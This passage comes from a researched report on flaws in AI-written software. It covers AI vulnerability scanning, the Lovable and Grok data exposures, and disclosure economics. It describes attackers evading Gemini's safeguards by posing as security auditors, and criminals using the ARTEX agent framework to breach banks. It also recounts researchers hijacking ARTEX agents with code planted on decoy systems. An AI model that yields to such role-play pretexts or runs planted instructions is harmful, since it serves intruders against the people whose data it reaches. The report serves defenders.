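A high count of reported flaws may also benefit users little. SRLabs gives the example of Anthropic's announcement that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software. When a reader of a security mailing list looked up the three published examples in February 2026, none appeared to have a CVE number, and two didn't appear in any release. Users benefit only after maintainers accept a report and release a fix, and the users install it.

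The people who run the AI can do some of the checking. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This spares the maintainers much of the sorting, but the senders still have to check that the findings are sound.

### The work left to people

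A reviewer first has to know what the program should forbid. An AI can guess that customers shouldn't see each other's invoices, because most businesses have that rule. A less common rule, such as letting support workers open invoices only for customers in their own region, has to be written down for the AI to know it.

SRLabs considers such rules the riskiest gap in AI review. Its auditors first review the code by hand so that they understand the system before sorting through AI findings. They use AI mainly afterwards, to look for anything they missed. For AI-written changes to permissions or payments, the firm recommends writing down the intended rule and testing that the program refuses at least one forbidden action. It also wants a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool's output.

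How much of the review AI can do affects what programmers need to learn. In PentesterLab's *When Code Is Cheap, What Happens to AppSec?* (2026), Louis Nyffenegger asks whether security training should focus less on writing safe code and more on reviewing code and writing clear requirements. Nyffenegger used Claude Code to review programs that verify digital login tokens, and found several ways to bypass the signature check.

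The remaining work is to confirm, rank and repair the flaws. A recent scan of curl gives some idea of how much of this AI can do. Anthropic's OSS Scanner is a free service that uses Mythos and other Claude models to find flaws in open-source projects and propose fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once on 5 November 2026.

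The curl team judged that 5 were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and 3 weren't bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, so applying its proposed fix without checking the claim would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

The 36 ordinary bugs were real mistakes, so the scanner was usually right about the code but wrong about how much the mistakes mattered. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's view that Mythos judges severity well, though some of the disagreement comes from curl's own policy, since the project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. A maintainer has to decide how unlikely an attack must be before it stops mattering, and reading the code more carefully can't settle that. Stenberg found the reports generally good but most of the flaws trivial, and he may withdraw from the service if that continues.

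Fixing the bugs also took people. Many reports included a proposed fix, and a few of these were almost exactly right, but more often a developer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Nearly two weeks after the reports arrived, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

A fix that removes the original flaw still needs its own review. In Surikov's experiment, between 15% and 22% of the AI's repairs introduced at least one kind of problem that the scanners hadn't reported before.

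## Why does the same knowledge help attackers, and have they used it?

Curl's developers use reports from AI tools to fix their program, but the code is public, so anyone can run similar tools on it and keep the results to themselves. Attackers used AI to break into banks and other organisations in 2026. There is much less evidence that they have exploited flaws in AI-written code.

### Where defender and attacker part

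An attacker could find and confirm the invoice flaw by following much the same steps as the auditor. Both have to work out what the program protects, find the place where the protection is missing, and test whether they are right.

The auditor then reports the flaw so that the developers can fix it, while the attacker tells nobody and collects other customers' invoices for as long as the flaw lasts.

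The auditor also has the owner's permission and works on a test copy, whereas an attacker tries the flaw on the live site with customers' data. These differences matter a great deal to the customers, but the auditor and the attacker need the same knowledge.

Confirming a flaw often means building an exploit. Many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless, so a careful defender shows that a flaw can be exploited before asking a developer to fix it. In Deng and colleagues' audit of 200 applications, the testing agent tried to construct a request that would trigger each flaw. An attacker could send the same request to steal data.

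A company's own reviewers have one advantage over outside attackers, which is that they can read the source code. An outsider attacking a private application can usually see only what any visitor sees. If the software is open source, attackers can read the code too.

The overlap also makes it hard for an AI company to tell whether its model is helping a defender or an attacker, since both might make very similar requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a hacking group, apparently linked to China, that told Google's Gemini model to act as a senior security auditor and presented its search for flaws in routers as research.

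Other attackers experimented with giving a model a public collection of more than 85,000 vulnerability reports to help it analyse code more like an expert. Outside researchers had written the reports for defenders and submitted them to a Chinese bug bounty platform, a service that collects such reports.

Security teams hire people to run *penetration tests*, which are attempts to break into a system with its owner's permission. Zorz (2026) points out in *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* that attackers have long repurposed the testers' programs, such as Cobalt Strike and Metasploit.

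### Knowing the model without reading the program

AI authorship adds to this old problem because a popular model can repeat the same mistake in code for many unrelated customers, whereas a programmer's bad habits affect only the programs he or she works on. Someone who has studied code the model has written can make a reasonable guess about the weak points of an application they have never read.

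Several studies described earlier found such repetition, even between models from different companies. But models don't repeat themselves exactly, and Deng and colleagues sometimes got different results from identical runs.

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), at the Technion in Israel, had six AI models write 1,050 programs, such as online shops, blogs and dashboards, and searched the code with two scanners. To test how well an outsider could guess an application's flaws, they then tried to predict which types the scanners would find in it. They knew which model had written the application and what functions a visitor could see, but did not use its source code.

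Their headline success rate is 85.67%. An application counted as a success if the scanner had found at least one of the predicted types of flaw. With the scanner used for this figure, the predictions named about eight types per application on average, so a prediction could be wrong about seven of them and still count as a success.

The 85.67% was also the best of 12 results. It came from Claude 4.5 Opus and one scanner, in a test on types of applications that the researchers had left out while preparing the predictions. The other results in that test ranged from 57% to just over 85%.

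None of these percentages measures an attacker's chance of breaking in. With a correct prediction, an attacker knows what type of flaw to look for but still has to find and exploit it. Kordonsky and colleagues warn against reading their success rate as proof that an application can be compromised. In a sample they checked by hand, 82% of one scanner's findings and 74% of the other's were genuine insecure patterns. Even a genuine insecure pattern may be harmless if outsiders can't reach it.

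Many of the predictions were wrong. Of the types predicted by the most accurate model, 54.4% matched a finding, compared with 36.2% for the next best model. But the method did far better than chance. It had at least one match in 72.5% of applications, compared with 20.3% for random lists of the same length. With the other scanner, the figures were 69.4% and 10.1%.

When the researchers used what they knew about one model to predict flaws in another model's code, the share of findings they predicted fell by 16.4 percentage points on average, but not to zero. So some of the knowledge is specific to one model, and some applies more widely. It is unclear how widely, because the study included no human-written applications. Experienced attackers already guess at likely flaws from what a website does, whoever wrote it, and nobody has shown that flaws are easier to guess in AI-written applications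 than in human-written ones.

Real applications would also be harder to predict than those in the study. An attacker would first have to work out which model wrote the code, and a project changed dozens of times may contain work by several models and people. Newer models have since replaced some of the studied models, and their habits may differ. But an application can stay online for years after the model that wrote it has gone out of use.

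Kordonsky and colleagues think their results mainly help defenders. A model's developer could test each new version on the features that earlier versions got wrong. It could also add a security check whenever the model writes sensitive code, such as a login or payment function, or have another program rewrite that code. The researchers want evaluations to track the mistakes a model repeats across programs, as well as the total number of flaws.

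A recurring flaw can also help defenders, because a developer who corrects it in the model makes every application the model writes afterwards safer. Applications already online keep the flaw until somebody repairs them.

### What researchers found open

Most public incidents involving AI-built software are exposures, meaning strangers could have reached the data. An exposure doesn't show that anyone with bad intentions did.

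The best-documented case involves the application builder Lovable. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, explains that applications built with Lovable keep their data in an outside database service, and that the rules on who may read which records were often missing or wrong. This is the same kind of mistake as the invoice flaw, but it affected many unrelated applications.

Palmer and a colleague discovered the problem in March 2025. They scanned 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase and found inadequate rules in 170 of them, about 10%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services. On one site they could read the email addresses of about 500 users, and they later added a record marked as paid.

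The scan covered only the projects' home pages, so it probably missed some cases. The showcase projects also weren't a random sample, so the 10% isn't an estimate for everything built with Lovable.

Both researchers worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, and the two sides disagree about who was at fault. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the American government's record of the vulnerability, marks it as disputed because Lovable says each customer is responsible for protecting their application's data. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

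Lovable's position assumes that its customers know they have something to protect, but many people who vibe-code an application don't. In April 2025 Lovable added a security scan. According to Palmer, it checked only whether an access rule existed, not whether the rule was correct, so an application could pass the scan and still have an open database.

Palmer notified the companies that somebody was already exploiting the flaw, and gave the example of an engineer at the software company Palantir. The engineer had found the flaw independently and demonstrated it publicly by retrieving people's debts and home addresses. The US agency CISA reviewed the case in June 2025 and listed the exploitation as a proof of concept, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). So the case shows that strangers could read people's private data and that researchers did, but it doesn't show a criminal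 attack.

Later searches found more exposed data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with Lovable and three other services. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Some came from employees who had published internal tools without security training or their company's oversight.

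The largest recent case involves Grok, the AI assistant made by SpaceXSI, formerly xAI. In November 2026 the security company Claroc examined 37,571 applications that people had built by describing them to Grok, and found that 35,578 could be opened without signing in. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reports that most of these were games, calculators and landing pages. About one in ten contained internal business data or personal data, including a briefing on a patient in intensive care. Claroc rated the material in roughly 700 applications, about 2%, as high or critical.

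Most of this exposure had little to do with the code Grok wrote. When Claroc published an application from a paid account, the option "Anyone with the link" was already selected. Other people can discover an application's address, though its creator might assume that the random words in it keep it private. When Claroc shared an application from ChatGPT's equivalent service, the setting was "Only me" until the researchers changed it.

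SpaceXSI disputes some of this. According to Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026), the company replied that publishing takes several deliberate steps and that its employees' accounts use private settings by default. Claroc accepts that creators choose to publish but objects to the setting they find when they do.

Claroc also found a real flaw in code written by Grok, but only in a test application that Claroc had built, a customer list for a sales team of four. Grok added sign-in buttons without being asked, but its code made everyone who signed in a member of the team before checking whether they belonged to it. The check therefore always passed, and uninvited users could read, change and delete customer records. The sign-in page would have reassured most owners. Nobody knows how many other applications written by Grok have the same flaw.

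Popular AI (2026) notes in *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* that it is also unknown whether anyone besides the researchers collected the exposed data. SpaceXSI took down the 24 applications built by its own staff and staff at the social network X.

### Packages that don't exist

Models also sometimes recommend *packages* that don't exist. A package is a ready-made piece of code that programmers build on, and anyone can publish one in a public registry. An attacker could register the invented name and publish harmful code under it, and the next person to follow the model's advice would install that code. This risk, too, depends on recurring mistakes, because an invented name is useful to an attacker only if models suggest it again.

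The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested the idea by publishing a harmless, empty package under a name that models had made up. In 2024 he reported more than 30,000 downloads in three months. His test showed that such an attack is possible.

### Criminals with a zero-day

So far, researchers have been the ones finding the flaws in AI-written code. Criminals and state-backed groups also use AI to look for flaws, but in software generally.

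In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Several criminal groups had planned to use it against many targets at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (a second identity check) in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems, but the attackers would still have needed a valid username and password for each target.

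Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't believe the model was Gemini. The exploit contained long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and a made-up severity score. These are good signs that an AI wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that an AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then used a model to write the code.

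But the type of flaw fits Google's conclusion. A developer had built an exception into the login rules that contradicted the rules' purpose. Traditional scanners tend to miss such mistakes, but Google thinks the best language models are good at spotting them because they can compare what the code does with what the developer apparently intended.

The plan seems to have failed, and there are no known victims. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with their use of the exploit. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* reports that John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's group, believes there are probably many more AI-developed zero-days that nobody has traced,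 an informed guess that is inherently hard to check.

State-backed groups have used AI for more routine work. Google saw a North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thinks the group could hardly have built up its collection of exploits without AI.

### The ARTEX intrusions

The clearest harm comes from ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. ARTEX can use language models from many companies but has none of its own. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates its release to July 2026 and its first known use in break-ins to August.

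The developer intended ARTEX for authorised tests. After reports of misuse, he withdrew the code in October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). By then other people had made copies, and a commercial version existed. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX installations on the public internet, though some may belong to honest testers rather than attackers.

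The best-known victims are South Korean financial firms. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported on 6 October that the attacks had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. Eight days later, the count was 16 firms and about 100,000 records, according to Park (2026) in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. The FBI says the thefts it links to ARTEX affected about 67,000 people. The higher Korean count covers all the attacks in which officials suspect AI agents were used, so it may include some made with other tools.

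The security company CrowdStrike traced a campaign against Korean financial firms to a Chinese-speaking hacker who used ARTEX and Anthropic's Claude (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*). Greig reports that Amazon found groups of other ARTEX users who stole access keys for AI services and used them to pay for the models that searched for more keys.

The extent of the harm is less clear in another attack, which involved customers of the ConnectWise Cloud Backup service. The FBI's alert of 13 November stated that the attack had enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reproduced the FBI's text six days later, mentions only attempted sign-ins to those accounts. It is safer to rely on the weaker version, which leaves open whether the sign-ins succeeded.

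ARTEX speeds up attacks. The FBI says some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that people with little technical skill can now run complicated attacks on several targets at once. The known users also include state-backed groups, which are presumably skilled, so their successes don't show what a beginner could do.

ARTEX is particularly good at finding supplier portals, staff applications, old services and other systems that get less attention than a company's main products. Internal tools that employees vibe-coded would fit that description. But the FBI doesn't say that an AI wrote any of the software the attackers broke into, and the old services may well predate coding agents.

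Researchers soon used the same skill against ARTEX itself. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) describes three teams that published their findings in late November. Two of them planted code on decoy systems in a laboratory and got ARTEX to run it. The company NebuSec succeeded in 33 of 36 runs, though it had picked the six decoys itself. In its set-up, the planted code ran where ARTEX keeps its operator's passwords and keys.

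The third team, Café Security Research, reached the same conclusion by reading the source code, without running the program. It found two missing checks in ARTEX, which skips the step where someone would approve an agent's actions and doesn't properly limit the agents' commands to the agreed targets.

These findings can help a bank attacked with ARTEX, but they could also help a thief steal an honest tester's keys. The Hacker News doesn't report that an AI wrote ARTEX, so ARTEX's flaws aren't evidence about AI-written code.

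### Which cases involve AI-written code?

People often use the term "AI attacks" for both attacks that use AI, whatever software they target, and attacks on AI-written code, whether or not the attacker uses AI. The table sorts the main cases by this distinction.

| Case | AI-written target? | Attacker used AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable databases, 2025 | Yes | No attacker known | Exposure, and researchers read real data |
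| Grok applications, 2026 | Yes, but the main cause was a sharing setting | No attacker known | Exposure |
| Invented package names | No, but a model supplied the name | No attacker known | Possibility |
| Google's zero-day case, 2026 | Not reported | Yes, in Google's judgement | Attempt, no known victims |
| ARTEX in South Korea, 2026 | Not reported | Yes | Harm, with personal data stolen |

None of these cases is a confirmed criminal attack on a flaw that an AI wrote. There is strong evidence that attackers use AI, but the evidence that they exploit AI-written code consists mostly of exploitable flaws that researchers found first.

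Attackers may be exploiting flaws in AI-written code without anyone having confirmed it. To confirm a case, investigators would have to identify the flaw the attacker used and then establish that an AI wrote the faulty lines. Georgia Tech's researchers couldn't establish AI authorship for most of the OpenClaw advisories. Their tracker also counts flaws whether or not anyone has attacked them.

Some attacks may leave little trace. When a permission check is missing, a user's request for a stranger's invoice looks much like a request for their own, and the owner of a vibe-coded application may not keep records of either. The Lovable and Grok exposures became public because researchers looked for them and published their findings, and an attacker would have no reason to publish.

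Breach reports could settle more of these cases if they identified the exploited flaw and who or what wrote the code. Few companies could supply that information today, because they don't keep the kind of records that Aitel and Geer propose.

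## Does the skill help attackers more than defenders?

Attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, but they may not benefit equally. Skill in finding flaws in AI-written code would help attackers more if they could usually exploit those flaws sooner, with fewer resources or in more places than defenders could fix them.

### One flaw is enough

*Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 workshop paper by Rescorla, credits the security researcher Ross Anderson with the argument that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, which is easier than finding all of them, as a defender must.

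The argument is sound, but an imperfect review is still useful. Suppose an application has six flaws, the median among the flawed applications in Deng and colleagues' audit, and a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each one. The reviewer has only a 53% chance of finding all six, but the attacker has to find a flaw that the reviewer missed. If the attacker has a 30% chance of finding any given flaw, the review reduces the chance of finding at least one from 88% to 17%.

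These invented figures assume that the attacker and the reviewer search independently. If both use the same AI tool, the attacker will mostly find flaws that the reviewer has already fixed, so the review protects even more. An attacker who has a better tool, or who knows a kind of flaw that the reviewer's tool can't detect, will do better than 17%.

Defenders can also limit what an attacker gains from a single flaw. In a RAND Corporation study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) suggest that defenders assume someone has already broken in and design their systems to contain the damage. For example, if the invoice page can't read the password table, a flaw in that page exposes only invoices. Coding agents seldom add such limits unless someone asks for them, so Anderson's argument is stronger for a quickly built application than for a well-designed one.

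### The same flaw in thousands of applications

A recurring flaw is more useful to an attacker than a one-off mistake, because the attacker can study it once and use it against many targets. Defenders can reuse their work too, but only if someone can repair many applications at once.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a service has built 10,000 applications, and 3,000 of them have the same missing permission check. In one case, the service repairs 90% of the flawed applications over a week. In the other, it writes to each owner, and 20% of them make the repair within the next four weeks. The table counts exposure in application-days, so one flawed application that stays online for ten days adds ten.

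| After 90 days | Service repairs 90% | Owners told singly, 20% act | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 2,700 | 600 | 0 |
| Still open | 300 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Application-days of exposure | 36,450 | 224,400 | 270,000 |

The letters to owners prevent only 17% of the exposure, compared with 86.5% when the service makes the repairs. Getting owners to act faster would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining exposure comes from the 2,400 who never act. If all 600 who acted had done so on the first day, the total would still be 216,000.

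An attacker trying this service's applications at random would at first find the flaw in about one in three. That rate would fall to about one in four after the letters, and to about one in 33 after the service made its own repairs.

These totals leave out new applications. If the service builds another 100 a day and the model keeps making the mistake at the same rate, 30 more flawed applications go online every day. After 90 days there would be 2,700, as many as the service repaired. The service therefore has to correct the model or its instructions as well.

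A company that hosts the applications it builds may be able to make such repairs itself. The maker of a coding agent usually can't, because users run the finished code wherever they like. Even a hosting company may decline to make the repairs, as the dispute over the Lovable databases suggests.

### Repairs that never come, and repairs that break things

Ablon and Bogart call a vulnerability "immortal" if it is in a product that its maker no longer updates. They had commercial software in mind, but the term also fits many vibe-coded applications, because the owner may be unable to read the code, or may have lost interest after a month and left the site running.

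This argument for the strong claim is the hardest to answer. An owner who can't program can still switch the application off or ask an agent to fix the flaw, but only after receiving a warning and taking it seriously.

Defenders also have to repair the program without breaking it. An attacker who copies a shop's customer list doesn't care whether the shop can still take orders. If the automatic repairs in the invented example broke only 2% of the applications, 54 owners would lose a working application. A service might delay the whole repair for fear of that.

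Attackers also need working code, and the criminals' own errors probably helped spoil the zero-day plan that Google uncovered in 2026. But an attacker who fails at nine shops out of ten can still profit from the tenth, while a service that breaks nine out of ten will soon lose its customers.

### What defenders have and attackers lack

The owner of a private application has its source code and change history, so the owner's reviewers can notice that an agent has deleted a check, which an outsider can't do. Kordonsky and colleagues' predictions suggest that attackers can partly make up for this lack of access if they know the habits of the model that wrote the code. With open-source software, attackers can see the code and its history too. Owners of private applications also lose their advantage if they never look at the code.

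Defenders can also review code before releasing it. If they find a flaw then, nobody loses data, no user has to install an update, and attackers learn nothing. This is the best argument against the strong claim, because attackers have no comparable opportunity. But defenders often waste the chance, as most of the engineers in Bappy and colleagues' sessions did.

Changing the model or its instructions can prevent many future copies of a flaw, as the request for production-ready code did in Deng and colleagues' replay experiment. Knowing about that flaw then helps an attacker less against new applications, but just as much against old ones. A new model may also produce new recurring flaws, which both attackers and defenders have to discover.

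People can earn a lawful living from the skill. Companies pay for audits and penetration tests, and many reward outsiders who report flaws. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) write in *Taking Stock* that malicious buyers will almost always pay more for a vulnerability than the software's maker will, sometimes far more. Lawful work also offers attractions such as a steady salary and no risk of prison. But the pay comes mostly from organisations with security budgets. Hardly anyone will pay for an audit of a hobbyist's booking site, even if it holds a thousand home addresses.

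### Does finding flaws make software safer?

Security researchers were arguing about whether finding flaws is worthwhile long before AI wrote much code. The usual view is that every flaw a defender finds and fixes leaves attackers one fewer to use. Rescorla pointed out that publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, and that many people take months to install the fix. Perhaps nobody else would have found the flaw if the finder had kept quiet.

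He compared the expected harm from the two choices. If the finder discloses the flaw, attackers exploit it until people have installed the fix. Call this the public harm. If the finder stays silent, there is some probability *p* that an attacker will find the flaw independently. That attacker exploits it in secret for a while, which causes private harm, and then the flaw becomes known and the public harm follows anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if:

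```
p × (private harm + public harm) > public harm
```

Suppose the secret attacks would do half as much harm as the public ones. Disclosure then helps only if *p* is above two thirds.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla asked whether software runs out of flaws. Somebody will probably find any given flaw again if researchers are using up the supply, but seldom if the supply is practically endless. In public records of vulnerabilities, mostly from 1997 to 2002, he found a slow decline at best, with a half-life of about two and a half years, and he couldn't rule out that there was none. He also argued that, even if attackers eventually found every flaw, most people would rather suffer the harm later than now. He concluded that the evidence didn't justify the effort people were putting into finding and publishing flaws.

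In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter replied with more careful data than Rescorla's, which came from a database that could make old flaws look newer than they were. They used the change history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, to work out when each flaw had entered the code. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, 62% were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

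So the supply of flaws did seem to be shrinking, though slowly, since the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking, and reports also fall when people lose interest, but later evidence supports them. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, and found that both had become more secure. They also found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code, so better programming alone can't explain the improvement.

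A program can therefore get safer if people keep searching it for flaws and fixing what they find. Vibe-coded applications may not get enough attention for that, since work on a typical project in Deng and colleagues' collection stopped after little more than a week.

On the other hand, Rescorla's inequality supports finding flaws in most AI-written applications. He was considering programs installed on many people's computers, and he noted that the result could change if makers fixed flaws without disclosing them or if fixes spread faster. A flaw fixed before release causes no public harm. An online application usually runs in one place, so once the owner repairs that copy, an announcement gives attackers little to exploit. The right-hand side of the inequality is then close to zero, and finding the flaw is worthwhile even if *p* is small.

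Recurring flaws are the exception. In the invented example, a letter to 3,000 owners could easily reach an attacker while 2,400 of the applications were still vulnerable. If the service can't repair the applications itself, a public warning might do more harm than good, at least until somebody else finds the flaw.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The *rediscovery rate* is the chance that somebody else will find the same flaw. A high rate makes finding and fixing a flaw more useful, because an attacker would probably have found it too. It also makes delay more dangerous, as a post in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) explains. An honest second finder sends the software's maker a duplicate report, but if the finder is dishonest, attacks begin while the maker is still keeping the flaw secret.

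Two studies from 2017 produced quite different rates. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a collection. The figure was below 1% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years.

Herr and colleagues examined more than 2,600 serious vulnerabilities in four open-source products and found that at least two parties had separately reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. OpenSSL's figure is probably too low because its records are poor. They don't even show the best-known case, the Heartbleed flaw, which two teams found within days of each other in 2014 after it had gone unnoticed for years.

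Much of the difference between the studies comes from whose discoveries they compared. Ablon and Bogart took flaws found by specialists who wanted to exploit them and measured how often the same flaws later became public. Herr and colleagues counted how often any two parties reported the same flaw to the software's maker. Both miss criminals who find a flaw and tell nobody, so the true rates of rediscovery are probably higher.

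Ablon and Bogart thought attackers might have the advantage, since the exploits in their data lasted an average of 6.9 years and outsiders rarely found the same flaws. When two parties rarely find the same flaw, a defender who fixes one seldom removes the one an attacker is using.

AI tools appear to have made it more common for several people to find the same bug. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, as saying in April that its security team was now receiving duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. A month later the kernel's lead developer, Linus Torvalds, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the project's documentation now says that several researchers often find bugs of this kind on the same day. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software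 Samba, estimated in the mailing-list discussion that people report perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs more than once.

A third would be much higher than the overall rate in 2017, though not as far above Android's 21.9%. The figure is one developer's rough estimate, and some of the increase may come from more people looking. Different models also don't always find the same flaws. In a test described in Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, each of two models tended to succeed where the other failed, but the test was small and Semgrep sells security tools.

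Still, the change makes a large difference to Rescorla's inequality. With a *p* of 12.7%, disclosure helps only if secret attacks would do about seven times as much harm as public ones. With a *p* of one third, they need to do only twice as much. (This treats every second finder as an attacker, as Rescorla did to give disclosure the best possible chance.)

Repeated AI mistakes should raise the rate further. Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. He noted that if everyone found them in the same order, another researcher would soon find any flaw the first kept quiet. When a popular model's recurring mistakes are known, everyone can start looking in the same places. The Lovable case fits this pattern, since an engineer at Palantir found the flaw independently of Palmer.

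Nobody has measured the rediscovery rate for flaws in AI-written applications. Most of these applications are obscure, and few people will ever study any one of them closely. Obscurity hides an unusual flaw better than a recurring one, because an automated scan for a known pattern can reach obscure applications as easily as famous ones.

If the rate is now high, secrecy gives defenders less time. Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, argued in the same discussion that people should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. Tom's Hardware reports that Torvalds takes a similar view. Bagnall thought makers still had a reason to coordinate their fixes, because language models also make it easier to work out an exploit from a published fix.

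### Ability without skill

In his July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier gives a different reason to expect more attacks. In 1998, seven hackers told the US Senate that they could bring the internet down in half an hour. They were partly boasting, but at the time only skilled people could make such a threat. Later, people who knew little about computers could attack them with tools that others had written. AI has now made this gap between skill and ability much wider.

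Schneier worries that people who get this skill from an AI may miss the moral and ethical code that long training also instils. He thinks that code is why doctors very rarely poison people and bridge engineers very rarely blow up bridges, though any of them could. Someone who relies on an AI may not belong to a profession or feel bound by its rules.

He gives no figures for this. Long training might also deter people who mean harm, without making anyone more ethical. Either way, the training keeps dangerous people from gaining the ability, and AI removes that barrier.

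This doesn't quite support the strong claim, which is about skill. The attackers Schneier worries about don't have a reviewer's skill and, with a good enough tool, don't need it. Teaching more people to review AI-written code would therefore add little to what those attackers can do. It could help owners a good deal, because many of them can build software, such as a vibe-coded shop, without having the skill to secure it.

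Schneier notes that all these AI systems work better when skilled people use them, so skilled attackers gain as well. He also does not expect anyone to build a model that can repair code but not attack it, because both require the same knowledge.

### Does AI favour any defender who tries?

In 2025 some people argued that AI favoured any defender who made a real effort, because models were much better at noticing insecure code than at building an exploit. An exploit can take many steps, with little sign along the way of whether they are working. Building one used to be slow for experts too, taking a median of 22 days in Ablon and Bogart's data.

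That reason no longer holds, because building exploits is the skill in which Epoch AI found the clearest progress in 2026. But the conclusion could still be right if defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws first. The figures on actual attacks give that conclusion some support.

The security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities disclosed in the first half of 2026 that people had found with the help of AI. CyberScoop (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities disclosed in that period. The Next Web quotes Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's report, as calling AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

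The results of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos, look similar. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the programme had produced more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had become published CVE entries. Joos (2026) reports one confirmed attack on a flaw found through the programme.

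These figures are little evidence about flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret, because VulnCheck could count a discovery only if somebody had published it and credited AI. Criminals have no reason to do either. Attackers may also exploit more of the 1,061 later. Joos reports that, among the vulnerabilities attackers did exploit, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 in a year. In about 23% of cases, the first attack came on or before the day of disclosure.

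The figures also cover mostly widely used software, because a flaw in one small company's website rarely gets a CVE number. In that software, the large number of flaws found by AI hasn't yet led to a matching rise in attacks. This isn't evidence that the owners of vibe-coded applications are safe, and many of them aren't trying to secure their software.

Even an organisation that does make an effort can overlook some of its systems. The South Korean financial firms attacked in 2026 presumably had security staff, but tools like ARTEX look for the systems that such staff neglect. A bank that audits its payment system but not the tools its employees have vibe-coded leaves those tools undefended.

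### When each side gains

Defenders gain more from the skill when they use it before release, or when one organisation can repair nearly every copy of a flaw within days and stop the model from producing new ones. They also gain when a program has maintainers who will keep fixing it for years. In these conditions, a higher rediscovery rate makes their work more valuable, because attackers would soon have found more of the flaws they remove.

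Attackers gain more than defenders when an application holds valuable data and nobody is both willing and able to repair it. Their advantage is greatest when a recurring flaw has become widely known but most of the affected applications still have it. A higher rediscovery rate then harms the owners, because more attackers will find a flaw that nobody is going to fix.

The strong claim is therefore wrong as a general rule but probably right about neglected applications. Nobody knows what share of AI-written software is neglected. Deng and colleagues found flaws in most of the live applications they audited, but how many of those applications somebody still maintains is a separate question that matters at least as much.

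## What is done to keep the skill on the defenders' side?

Most rules and programmes that favour defenders are meant to get a flaw reported to someone who can fix it before an attacker uses it. They suit software that has a maker, a security contact and a team of programmers, but many vibe-coded applications have none of these.

### How coordinated disclosure works

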